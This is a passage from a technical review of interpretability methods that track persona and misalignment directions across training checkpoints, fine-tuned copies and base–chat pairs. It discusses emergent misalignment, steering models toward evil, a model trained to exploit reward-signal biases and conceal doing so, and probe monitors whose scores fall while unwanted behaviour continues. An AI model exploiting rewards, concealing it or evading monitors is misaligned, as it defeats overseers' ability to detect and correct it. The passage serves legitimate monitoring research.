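A direction can be reused across checkpoints of one training run without a fitted map, because the coordinates largely stay the same. But the direction for a trait may rotate during training, so a change in score between checkpoints may come from a change in the model or in the measure.

### Extracting persona vectors during pretraining

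Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour through 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, from 4.2 billion training tokens to 6.1 trillion. Eleven of the checkpoints come from the first 210 billion tokens, where the team expected the most change. From each checkpoint, they extracted a vector for every trait and added it back to that checkpoint while generating ten continuations of each of 20 neutral prompts. They set the steering strength as a fraction of the checkpoint's residual norm, which varied a lot early in training. The fraction was 0.3 for humour and 0.5 for the other three traits at every checkpoint.

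The first vectors that worked came from the checkpoint at about 13 billion tokens, or 0.22% of pretraining. The evil vector had nearly its full effect by then, while humour was still hard to steer at the end of the run. Some of the early results were crude. At 21 billion tokens, the unsteered model completed a sentence about how Alex would deal with business competitors by writing that he would produce things nobody else could. When steered, it wrote that the only way to get rid of them was to kill them.

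Random vectors of the same length had effects near zero, as did vectors computed from the same responses with shuffled labels. The real vectors' effects were three to ten times larger at every checkpoint tested, so disturbing the model in an arbitrary direction doesn't explain the results.

The representations had formed by the 0.22% point, but they may have formed earlier. Earlier checkpoints did not produce coherent text that expressed the traits, so the filter left no text to average. A missing point on a plot of steering effects over training therefore does not mean the effect was zero.

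Once extraction worked, the share of responses that passed the filter generally kept rising, but the steering effect did not follow it. Vectors from checkpoints with low pass rates could steer as strongly as those from later checkpoints. The pass rate reflects how well the model can play a character described in a prompt, which depends on its general fluency as well as on the trait.

### Why early vectors still work in the finished model

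Moskvoretskii and colleagues also added the vectors from each pretraining checkpoint to the finished Instruct model. Even the early vectors steered it, although later ones generally had larger effects. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones, which is an angle of more than 70 degrees. Vectors from neighbouring checkpoints were similar throughout, so this difference built up through many small changes.

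Steering strength may explain part of this. For evil, the team steered the Instruct model at 0.55 of its residual norm. At that strength, a vector with a cosine of 0.3 to the final direction pushes the model along that direction by 0.3 × 0.55 ≈ 0.17 of the norm, close to the 0.2 at which Wu and colleagues could make Llama write about the Eiffel Tower. A random vector would typically push it by less than 0.01. A strong push can therefore succeed even if most of it goes in other directions, so successful transfer at one high strength is weak evidence that two vectors are similar. Steering with the early vector after removing the shared component would show whether the other components contribute anything.

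The cosine may also understate how similar the early and late representations are, because a vector computed from few responses is noisy. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* computed vectors from random subsets of the available examples. For most behaviours, the vector from 100 pairs of examples had a cosine above 0.9 with the vector from 500 pairs. If random error shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, a cosine of 0.9 at 100 pairs would fall to about 0.55 at ten pairs, even if the true direction had not changed. Noise alone would lower the cosine to 0.3 only with two or three pairs, so much of the turn in OLMo-3 is probably real.

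Changing the extraction prompts can change a vector almost as much as changing the checkpoint. At the end of pretraining, Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted the evil vector in three ways: from descriptions of Alex, from dialogues and from short stories. The cosines between the three vectors were below 0.5. Each vector raised the evil rating in all three formats, by 4 to 26 points out of 100, although one of the nine increases was not statistically significant. Replacing the judge model had much less effect, and vectors for the same trait had cosines of at least 0.93. A cosine between checkpoints is therefore hard to interpret without also comparing vectors from different prompts at one checkpoint.

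Before these transfer tests, researchers mostly relied on cosine similarities between vectors. *Comparing representation vectors between llama 2 base and chat*, an early blog post that its author called a rough writeup, compared vectors for sycophancy, power-seeking and other behaviours in the two models. The cosines were near 1 in the first layers, then fell, and for some behaviours rose again to about 0.9 around layer 11. The post is now mainly of historical interest because it did not test whether a vector from the base model would steer the chat model.

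### Changes after pretraining

OLMo-3 goes through three training stages after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches it to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that a program can check.

When Moskvoretskii and colleagues re-extracted the vectors after SFT, the steering effect had fallen for impoliteness but risen for evil, sycophancy and humour. They suggest that these effects rose because vectors are easier to extract from instruction-tuned models. This is plausible, because a model that follows instructions well should produce clearer examples of the trait. The rise therefore may not mean that learning to imitate polite, helpful answers made the model easier to turn evil.

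They give the same explanation for a rise in evil after SFT in the transfer test, but I don't think it works there, because the vectors all came from pretraining checkpoints and nothing about extraction differed between the steered models. The rise could instead come from the switch from unfinished sentences about Alex to ordinary chat prompts. They also retuned the steering strength for the post-trained models, though for evil it changed only from 0.5 to 0.55.

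The steering effects for evil and sycophancy dropped after DPO, and RLVR reduced them only slightly further. The drop between SFT and DPO is easier to interpret than the earlier rise, because both models used the chat format. But a smaller effect doesn't show that the unsteered model became less evil or sycophantic.

A second model, Apertus-8B, gave broadly similar results. Vectors from its first public checkpoint, at 210 billion tokens (1.4% of pretraining), already steered it. Early vectors for impoliteness and sycophancy mostly still worked in the Instruct version, but evil vectors from before 13 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens had almost no effect there.

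Changes in steering strength also complicate the comparison with OLMo-3, even though the method is shared. Steering seemed to lose less of its effect in Apertus-Instruct than in OLMo-3-Instruct, but the team used higher strengths in Apertus-Instruct than in the base version. They raised the strength from 0.15 to 0.7 of the residual norm for impoliteness, and from 0.2 to 0.5 for sycophancy. The evil curve for Apertus pretraining also combines two strengths, 0.2 up to 4.2 trillion tokens and 0.5 afterwards, so a jump at that point could come from the setting alone. Scaling by the norm helps the comparison only if researchers use the same fraction throughout.

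### What can go wrong with a fixed direction

If a trait's direction rotates during training, measuring along a fixed direction can make the trait seem weaker than it is. Suppose a model's activations for sycophantic and ordinary answers differ by four units along $(1, 0)$ at an early checkpoint. At a later checkpoint they still differ by four units, but along $(0.5, 0.87)$. The difference along the old direction is now only two units, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model distinguishes sycophantic answers from ordinary ones half as strongly as before.

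Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, measured how much of a decline might come from keeping the probe fixed. They used checkpoints of an OLMo-3-7B model during reinforcement learning on code. Each prompt assigned tasks to several names, and a probe had to recover the task assigned to one of them. A probe fitted before the reinforcement learning and left unchanged fell in accuracy from 0.864 to 0.714, while one refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. Refitting thus removed about half of the apparent loss. The other half is less certain, because another measurement in the paper showed no clear trend in the refitted probe.

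Fine-tuning can cause the same problem. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested probes for four properties of prompts in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan left the probes unchanged and fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Depending on the type of LoRA, 43% to 54% of the probes lost at least 0.05 of AUROC. In a smaller follow-up, retraining the probes on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the loss. The models still represented the properties, but the old probes no longer matched the representation. Storing the weights at lower precision caused a loss of 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases.

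A fixed direction can remain useful even after a large rotation. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to separate unsafe from safe requests in four base models. Each base model had two successors, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on the outputs of a stronger model. The difference-of-means direction had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors, but the base-model probes' AUROC changed by no more than 0.027 on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words.

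These results are compatible with Duan's. Duan's probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 in 57% of cases, compared with only 8% for those trained on XSTest. Both papers found that the XSTest distinction survives updates well, but it would be risky to assume the same of sycophancy. AUROC can also stay steady when the scores for all texts shift together.

Such a shift can cause the opposite error, a false alarm. If training moves activations along the old direction for unrelated reasons, the projection score rises even though the trait has not become stronger. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They took directions for seven traits, including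 honesty and power-seeking, from four models before fine-tuning. Every ten training steps, they measured how far the average activation on 115 neutral prompts had moved along these directions.

Most of the movement was along a single axis, roughly towards less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. But two Llama runs that moved about equally far along it gave misaligned answers at very different rates, 4% and 29%. Using all seven projections worked much better. Nghiem and colleagues fitted a separate prediction rule for each model from measured behaviour. On new datasets, this approach missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. The fixed directions were useful here only after calibration, and the team warns that a different training set-up may require new calibration.

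The checkpoint from which the direction is taken can also bias the history. One small study looked at a single Llama-3.3-70B model that learned in three stages about biases in its reward signal, how to exploit them and how to resist questions about doing so. The study used latents from a sparse autoencoder, a dictionary of directions of which only a few are active at a time. Two latents associated with deflecting questions barely distinguished concealing answers from confessing ones after the first two stages, but clearly did after the third.

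This fits the idea that the last stage taught the model to deflect. But the study selected latents that were more active during concealment in the final model, which favours latents that look strongest at the end. Another latent showed its largest difference after the first stage, so the model may have represented concealment differently earlier on. All three versions also processed the same prewritten answers, so the study measured how they represented concealment in a text, not whether they would conceal anything themselves.

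### What can go wrong with re-extraction

Extracting the vector again at each checkpoint tracks a direction that changes during training, but a more accurate measurement can then be mistaken for a change in the model. Suppose an early vector comes from so few responses that its cosine with the accurate direction is 0.55, and its component perpendicular to that direction has no effect on the trait. A small push along this vector has about 55% of the effect of an equal push along the accurate direction. As more responses pass the filter at later checkpoints, the vector becomes more accurate and its steering effect nearly doubles. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the model has become easier to steer.

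Ravulapalli and Chadha's experiments on Pythia-1.4B contain a likely example. They refitted a probe at each checkpoint and tried to correct the model's wrong answers by steering it towards whichever answer the probe recovered from the activations. They then repeated the test, steering towards the correct answer instead but still using directions from the refitted probe.

| Training step | Errors corrected, probe's answer as target | Errors corrected, correct answer as target |
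|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 56 of 298 (19%) | 239 of 298 (80%) |
| 143,000 | 174 of 271 (64%) | 241 of 271 (89%) |

The first column suggests that the model became more than three times as easy to correct, while the second suggests that it was already easy to correct at step 8,000 and that the probe often chose the wrong target. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that these totals cannot fully separate the two explanations, and the layer also changed between checkpoints. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, the success rate with the correct target rose from 46% to 87% over the same steps, so its response to steering probably did change.

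Re-extracting the vector can also hide a change in what it represents. In OLMo-3, for example, sadism made up a growing share of the evil responses. Fewer of the model's sycophantic responses avoided addressing a problematic view as pretraining went on, so the later vector might have produced a different kind of sycophancy even if the steering effect had stayed constant. The share of sadism also grew in Apertus, but the change in sycophancy did not recur.

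It helps to use both a fixed vector and a re-extracted one on the same checkpoints, as Ravulapalli and Chadha's two probes show, but agreement between them would not show whether the trait had changed. If a model became more sycophantic without any change in how it represents sycophancy, the two vectors would be identical. A researcher would still have to rate the model's unsteered answers to the same questions at each checkpoint.

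### Measured drift and simulated drift

The size of the fixed-direction error depends on how far directions move, which varies greatly with the kind of training. *Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) tracked the average direction of activations on examples of a concept through three training runs: pretraining of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions; reinforcement learning of Qwen2-VL on questions about images; and reinforcement learning of Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics. It measured drift as one minus the cosine between the old and new directions.

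| Comparison | Drift | Approximate angle |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP pretraining, last block, from epoch 10 to the end | 0.65–0.87 | 70–83° |
| Qwen2-VL, last layer | 0.026 | 13° |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, average at each layer tested | below 0.000007 | below 0.3° |
| Two separate samples of 50 examples, no training | 0.014 | 10° |

The last row gives the average difference between directions for one visual concept from separate samples. This difference is about half the drift in Qwen2-VL and thousands of times the drift in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Researchers have to use the same examples at every checkpoint to detect drift as small as that in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

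The mathematics run was also a mild intervention. It used 500 problems and raised accuracy only from 51.2% to 53.6%, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning in general leaves directions unchanged. In Qwen2-VL the drift was almost entirely in the last layer, so a direction from an earlier layer would have been much safer to reuse.

These figures may understate how far a persona vector would turn, because Tang and colleagues average the positive examples without subtracting the negative ones. Suppose positive examples have an average activation of $(10, 1, 0)$ and negative examples $(10, 0, 0)$. After training, the positive average is $(10, 0, 1)$ and the negative one is unchanged. The difference of means has turned by 90 degrees, from $(0, 1, 0)$ to $(0, 0, 1)$, but the average direction of the positive examples has drifted by only 0.01, because the large first coordinate, which all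 texts share, dominates it. With these proportions, the tiny drift in the mathematics run could correspond to a turn of about two degrees in a difference-of-means vector, which would still be harmless.

A simulation gave a much more alarming result. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect toxic comments from language models' activations, scaled to unit length. They then simulated model updates by adding random noise to the activations, leaving the classifiers unchanged. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 per coordinate reduced AUROC from 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than chance.

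This noise turns the activation by about 31 degrees, not the roughly one degree the paper describes. Over 896 coordinates, the noise has a typical length of $0.02 \times \sqrt{896} \approx 0.6$, compared with 1 for the activation. Sahoo and colleagues also report a collapse when they added one fixed vector to every text's activation, which is surprising because an equal shift should hardly change the order of the scores. They acknowledge that real updates may cause a different kind of drift.

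Tsatsos's measurements suggest that real drift can be much less harmful than the simulated shift. Activations for individual prompts had cosines of 0.79 to 0.96 between the distilled reasoning models and the base models, or angles of about 16 to 38 degrees. The simulated shift falls within this range, but the old probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by at most about 0.01 in the distilled models. Training tends to move the activations of similar texts together, which can leave the order of their scores almost intact. Independent noise scrambles that order because it moves each text's activations in a different random direction.

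## Directions from separately fine-tuned copies of one model

Copies of one model fine-tuned on different data share a tokenizer, a width and nearly all their coordinates, so researchers can compute the cosine between two copies' directions without fitting a map between their activation spaces. A low cosine then probably reflects differences in what the copies learned or in how the researchers extracted the directions.

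Most of the evidence comes from emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that narrow harmful training can cause. In the original case, described in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on only insecure code, and it went on to suggest violence as a way to make quick money. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. Other teams have since produced emergent misalignment by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports. They usually ask the model a few open questions and measure the share of answers that a judge model rates as both coherent and misaligned.

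### The case for one shared direction

Soligo, Turner and colleagues argued in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that copies trained on different data develop nearly the same misalignment direction. They compared difference-of-means directions from several fine-tunes of one Qwen2.5 model. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the cosines between these directions were above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing one copy's direction from its activations at every layer cut its misalignment rate from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from two copies trained on other data eliminated 78% and 90% of their misalignment.

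Fine-tuning might shift activations in similar ways regardless of the training data, so high cosine similarities need a baseline. Nadaf compared three published fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, trained on the medical, financial and sports data. After removing a component common to all three, Nadaf still measured a similarity of 0.90 between their activation shifts, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes to the weights.

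These three datasets have the same form, however. In each one, a user asks for advice and the assistant gives a bad answer.

### Copies trained on code

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested whether the agreement holds when the same content takes a different form. They fine-tuned Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on advice, chat about unpopular tastes (such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos) and code. They also rewrote the medical advice and the chat as programming tasks with the same content. The table gives the cosine between the resulting directions, averaged across layers.

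| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

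The format of the fine-tuning data mattered more than its content here. The directions from dangerous medical advice and harmless musical preferences had a cosine of 0.80, while those from the same medical advice in two formats had a cosine of only 0.46. Format also affected behaviour, with the code versions of the data producing 52.5% less misalignment on average. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found a similar pattern without looking at directions. Misalignment carried over to new topics when the task, such as tutoring, stayed the same, but dropped sharply when the task changed.

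Li and colleagues then removed directions from the Olmo copy trained on bad medical advice, which had given misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code copy raised it to 15.28%.

This is strong evidence that the two directions are not interchangeable, but it doesn't show that the code direction represents good behaviour. Removing a direction sets every activation's projection to zero, which may be far from the model's normal value. If ordinary activations have a projection of 10 along the code direction, removing it amounts to steering by −10 on every text. The comparison doesn't include a random direction of the same kind, which would help show whether the increase was specific to the code direction. In Nadaf's Qwen model, removing a random subspace hardly changed the misalignment rate.

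### What a code-derived direction contains

A direction from a copy fine-tuned on code may represent a tendency to write code more than misalignment. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four small models on insecure code and subtracted each original model's average activation from that of its fine-tuned copy on the same prompts. Syed called the result a misalignment direction but tested it mainly on unsolicited code. The Qwen copy put code or references to insecure coding in 76 of its answers to 115 non-coding prompts, compared with 4 for the original model. Subtracting the direction reduced the number of such answers by 21 to 51, depending on the model.

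As a control, Syed fine-tuned Qwen on secure code and found no separation from the original model, with an effect size of 0.0. This would suggest that the direction depends on the code being insecure, but an effect size of zero is suspicious because training on any code should shift the activations at least a little.

Copies fine-tuned on insecure code may also show little misalignment. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, and the insecure-code copies had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions that Betley and colleagues used. A difference-of-means direction from such a copy would mostly reflect whatever else the training changed.

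A large code component could make the cosine between two copies' shifts low even if they share a misalignment component. Suppose activations have three coordinates, for misalignment, advice and code. If medical training shifts the activations by $(2, 1, 0)$ and code training shifts them by $(2, 0, 10)$, both copies move equally far towards misalignment, but the cosine between the shifts is only 0.18, which happens to match the value for financial advice and insecure code in Olmo. This explanation works less well for the negative cosines, because the other components would also have to point in partly opposite directions.

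### What defenders of a shared direction can still maintain

Nadaf looked for common structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same response through the model twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected the described speaker, not the words. Nadaf collected these differences separately for medicine, finance, sports and code, and kept the four main directions in each domain.

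The four resulting subspaces had an average overlap of 0.51, on a scale where 1 means identical and random subspaces would score 0.0008. The shared core contained 89% of the code subspace. This is the best evidence that a model can have a common representation of recklessness even if its code-trained and advice-trained copies have dissimilar difference-of-means directions.

Removing the shared subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered the misalignment rate from 27.7% to 0.0%, and adding it to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. But removing it during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in its training data, so this may have removed the ability to play any bad character. Removing the subspace from an already fine-tuned copy eliminated only 36% of the misalignment.

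These interventions don't settle the dispute about code. The copies Nadaf trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, no more often than copies trained on the same code with an educational framing. The gradients at the start of training differed only slightly between the two framings.

Two directions can also have similar effects on behaviour without being similar vectors. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) took directions from copies of Qwen3.5-27B trained on code and on the three kinds of advice, and adding each one to the original model increased harmful answers. Low cosines are weak evidence against shared structure for another reason. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) found that, in dialogue models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, raw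 cosines missed information about personas that a supervised linear method could recover.

The defensible claim is therefore only that copies trained on similar advice data share a direction, and that copies trained on other data may share a component of their directions. Neither this claim nor the original implies that one copy's difference of means is a suitable measure for all the others.

### Shared attention heads

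Similar directions could still come from different internal computations. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked at which attention heads produce the direction in three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, again trained on medical, financial and sports advice. They ran the original model, replaced one head's output with the same head's output from a fine-tuned copy, and measured how much closer the activation at layer 23 came to that copy's misalignment direction.

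Three of the 368 heads were among the top five in every copy: heads 1 and 4 in layer 21, and head 3 in layer 18. To test whether the top heads mattered for behaviour, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with the outputs those heads would have had in the original model.

| Training data | Misalignment rate | Five selected heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
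|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The selected heads clearly contribute to misalignment, although the rates come from only nine prompts with 16 answers each. They contribute less in the medical copy, where most of the misalignment remained.

All three copies inherited their heads from one model, and a head can serve several purposes, so a head in the same location may not have the same function in each copy. Haseeb and Tahir therefore transplanted the outputs of the three shared heads from one copy into another. They measured how much the recipient preferred a fixed misaligned answer to an aligned one, and expressed the result as a fraction of the effect of the recipient's own heads. The average fraction ranged from 0.59 (medical to financial) to 1.19 (sports to medical). On individual prompts, the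 fraction ranged from 0.02 to 2.73.

Haseeb and Tahir conclude that the heads are partly interchangeable, not that they perform identical computations. Even partial interchangeability might not be specific to misalignment. They had a fourth copy trained on good medical advice but did not use it as a donor. Doing so would have shown how much of the effect any fine-tune's heads can reproduce. All three directions were extracted from the same misaligned and aligned answers, which the medical copy generated. This makes the directions easier to compare, but it may also make them more alike than if each had been extracted from its own copy's answers.

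### The same trait under another persona

A trait's direction can change even without fine-tuning. Researchers usually extract trait vectors while the model acts as its default assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (ICML 2026) re-extracted them while prompts made the model play other characters. The vector for a trait such as assertiveness depended on the character, and differences between vectors corresponded to differences in steering effects and probe performance. A standard vector may therefore work worst when developers most need it, which is when the model has stopped behaving like the assistant.

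The same direction can steer a model under several personas but affect its behaviour differently in each. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) extracted a direction for the assistant's preferences between tasks and used it to steer the model under six personas. Steering towards one task and away from another changed the probability of choosing the first from about 0.05 to 0.95 on average. But on open-ended prompts, steering along this direction at the same strength could make an evil persona more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian.

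If harmful fine-tuning changes a model's default character, the copies may have the same problem. But a prompt that tells a model to be evil is an imperfect substitute for fine-tuning. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuned copies gave more evil answers to prompts whose activations in the original model were closer to those of the training data. Across four models trained on insecure code, the rank correlation between distance from the training data and evil answers averaged −0.75, compared with −0.08 when the original models received an evil system prompt instead. In one of the four, Olmo, the two correlations were nearly equal, at −0.65 and −0.66. In the other three, a persona vector extracted with evil prompts might not represent what fine-tuning changed.

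### Reading many versions with one standard direction

A fixed direction can give equally misaligned copies very different scores. Suppose a developer monitors new fine-tunes with the direction from Olmo's medical copy, and each new copy's activations have moved five units along its own misalignment direction. With the cosines that Li and colleagues measured, the projection score would rise by about 3.9 for the financial copy and fall by 0.2 for the insecure-code copy, so the developer would flag only the financial copy.

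The choice of test prompts also affects the comparison. Misaligned answers are more common on prompts close to a copy's training data, so the same prompts may be a more sensitive test for an advice-trained copy than for a code-trained one.

Two copies with the same overall misalignment rate can differ in how they misbehave. Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, and expressed each increase as a fraction of the largest increase possible from the original model's rate. An increase from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5. Among pairs of fine-tunes with identical rates on the usual eight questions, the largest difference in any one behaviour had a median of 0.28, four times what resampling the test items would produce. Many of these pairs come from different base models, so the figure for copies of one model could be smaller. Still, a developer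 could not tell from a single misalignment score whether a new version had become more deceptive or more discriminatory.

Using directions from several kinds of fine-tune and from the original model would cover more cases. Each fine-tune would need a benign control in the same format, such as secure code for a code-trained copy, to separate misalignment from the effects of the format. The scores would still be hard to compare if developers had trained some versions to score low. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that when the probe stays fixed during such training, its score can fall while the unwanted behaviour continues.

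## Crosscoders that compare a base model with its chat version

Unlike the measures described so far, a crosscoder can compare two models without anyone first naming a trait. It learns thousands of directions from both models' activations at once, without labels, and the lengths of those directions in each model suggest which concepts matter in both models and which matter in only one. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and used it to compare Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model. Later work, such as *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025), has applied it to snapshots of a pretraining run.

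### How a crosscoder works

A researcher runs the same text through both models and records the residual stream at the same layer and token. An encoder turns each pair of activations into a single list of numbers, one for each latent in the dictionary:

$$f_j(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_j^{\text{base}}\cdot h^{\text{base}}(x) + e_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot h^{\text{chat}}(x) + b_j\big)$$

The crosscoder learns the encoder vectors $e_j$ and the offset $b_j$ during training. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so $f_j(x)$ is zero unless latent $j$ is active. A decoder then reconstructs each model's activation from this shared list, using a separate direction for each model:

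$$\tilde h^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}} + c^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}} + c^{\text{chat}}$$

Here $c^{\text{base}}$ and $c^{\text{chat}}$ are constant offsets. Training minimizes the reconstruction error in both models plus a sparsity penalty with weight $\mu$:

$$\sum_{m}\lVert h^{m}(x)-\tilde h^{m}(x)\rVert^2 + \mu\sum_j f_j(x)\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big)$$

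The penalty, called an L1 penalty, grows with the total size of the latents' contributions, so the crosscoder learns to reconstruct the activations for each text using only a few latents. For example, suppose a latent that activates on requests for dangerous instructions has a chat direction of length 1 and a base direction of length 0.05. When its activation is 8, it adds a vector of length 8 to the reconstructed chat activation and a vector of length 0.4 to the reconstructed base activation.

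This procedure pairs one direction from each model because both help to reconstruct the same texts, so it doesn't need to fit a map between the models. Each direction can point anywhere in its own model's space.

However, the two models share the activation $f_j(x)$, so a crosscoder doesn't give each model its own score on a text. In the example, the contributions have a ratio of 20 to 1 on every text. This latent could not show if the chat model represented the concept more strongly on one prompt and the base model on another. The comparison is between two fixed lengths, which summarize all the training texts.

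### Sorting latents by length

To sort the latents, researchers use the relative norm difference:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert-\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right)$$

The value is 0 if the chat direction has zero length, 0.5 if the lengths are equal, and 1 if the base direction has zero length. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) calls a latent base-only below 0.1, shared between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only above 0.9. The latent in the example has a chat norm of 1.0 and a base norm of 0.05, so its value is $\frac{1}{2}(1 + 0.95) = 0.975$ and it is chat-only. A latent is chat-only whenever its base direction is less than a fifth as long as its chat direction.

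Lindsey and colleagues found three clear groups of latents in Claude 3 Sonnet. Of 1 million latents, between 4,000 and 5,000 were specific to each model and nearly all the rest were shared. The two directions of each shared latent were almost always closely aligned, though for a few thousand latents the correlation was very low or negative. Most of the model-specific latents were not immediately interpretable.

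Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, found the same three groups in Gemma 2 2B. They counted about 225 of their crosscoder's 16,384 latents as chat-specific and 60 as base-specific. Minder and colleagues sorted the same latents with their own cut-offs and got 265 and 98. Such counts depend on the cut-offs, so they are a poor measure of how much two models differ.

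### How the penalty creates false chat-only latents

The three groups arise partly because the penalty adds the two lengths together. Shortening a base direction of length 0.05 reduces the penalty as much as shortening a chat direction of length 1 by the same small amount, so small lengths tend to shrink to zero. If the penalty instead used the length of the two directions joined into one vector, shortening the base direction would reduce it only about a twentieth as much. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025), Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues note that this alternative doesn't produce model-specific latents.

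Minder and colleagues identify two ways in which the L1 penalty can make a concept look specific to the chat model when the base model has it too. The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept adds 1 unit to the chat activations and 0.3 units to the base activations whenever it appears. If its true contribution to a model is $a$ and the latent contributes $c$, the loss for that model is $(a-c)^2 + \mu c$, where $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. The loss is smallest at $c = a - \mu/2$, or at zero if that value is negative. With $\mu = 0.8$, the chat contribution shrinks from 1 to 0.6 and the base contribution from 0.3 to 0. The relative norm difference is then 1, so the latent counts as chat-only, although the true contributions would give 0.85, which is outside the chat-only range.

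The other artefact, latent decoupling, splits one shared concept into two latents. Suppose both models represent a concept with a direction of length 1 and the activation is 5. Before multiplying by $\mu$, the penalty for a single shared latent is $5 \times (1+1) = 10$. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that are active together have a penalty of 5 each, for the same total of 10, and reconstruct the activations equally well, so the loss does not favour the shared latent.

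Minder and colleagues looked for such twins in a crosscoder they trained on Gemma 2 2B. They found 109 pairs of a chat-only latent and a base-only latent whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. But in about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were mostly active on different texts. Some of these pairs may be concepts that both models represent in the same way but use in different contexts, which would be a real difference between the models, though not a new concept.

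### Latent scaling

To check whether a chat-only latent is really absent from the base model, Minder and colleagues measure how well its chat direction explains each model's activations. For each model $m$, they find the multiplier that fits best:

$$\beta_j^{m} = \arg\min_{\beta}\sum_i \lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{m}(x_i)\rVert^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

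A ratio $\nu_j$ near 0 suggests that the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 suggests that both models have it equally. This technique is called latent scaling.

The least-squares problem has an exact solution. Writing $p^{m}(x)$ for model $m$'s projection score along the chat direction, the ratio becomes

$$\nu_j = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\,p^{\text{base}}(x_i)}{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\,p^{\text{chat}}(x_i)}.$$

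Latent scaling therefore compares the two models' projection scores along one fixed direction, giving more weight to texts where the latent is more active. Like any score along a fixed direction, it understates how strongly the base model represents a concept if the base model's direction for that concept is rotated. A component unrelated to the concept can also raise the ratio if it lies along the fixed direction in both models.

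The ratio $\nu_j$ also combines how strongly a concept appears with how often. It is 0.5 if the base model has the concept at half the strength on every text where the latent is active, or at full strength on only half of those texts.

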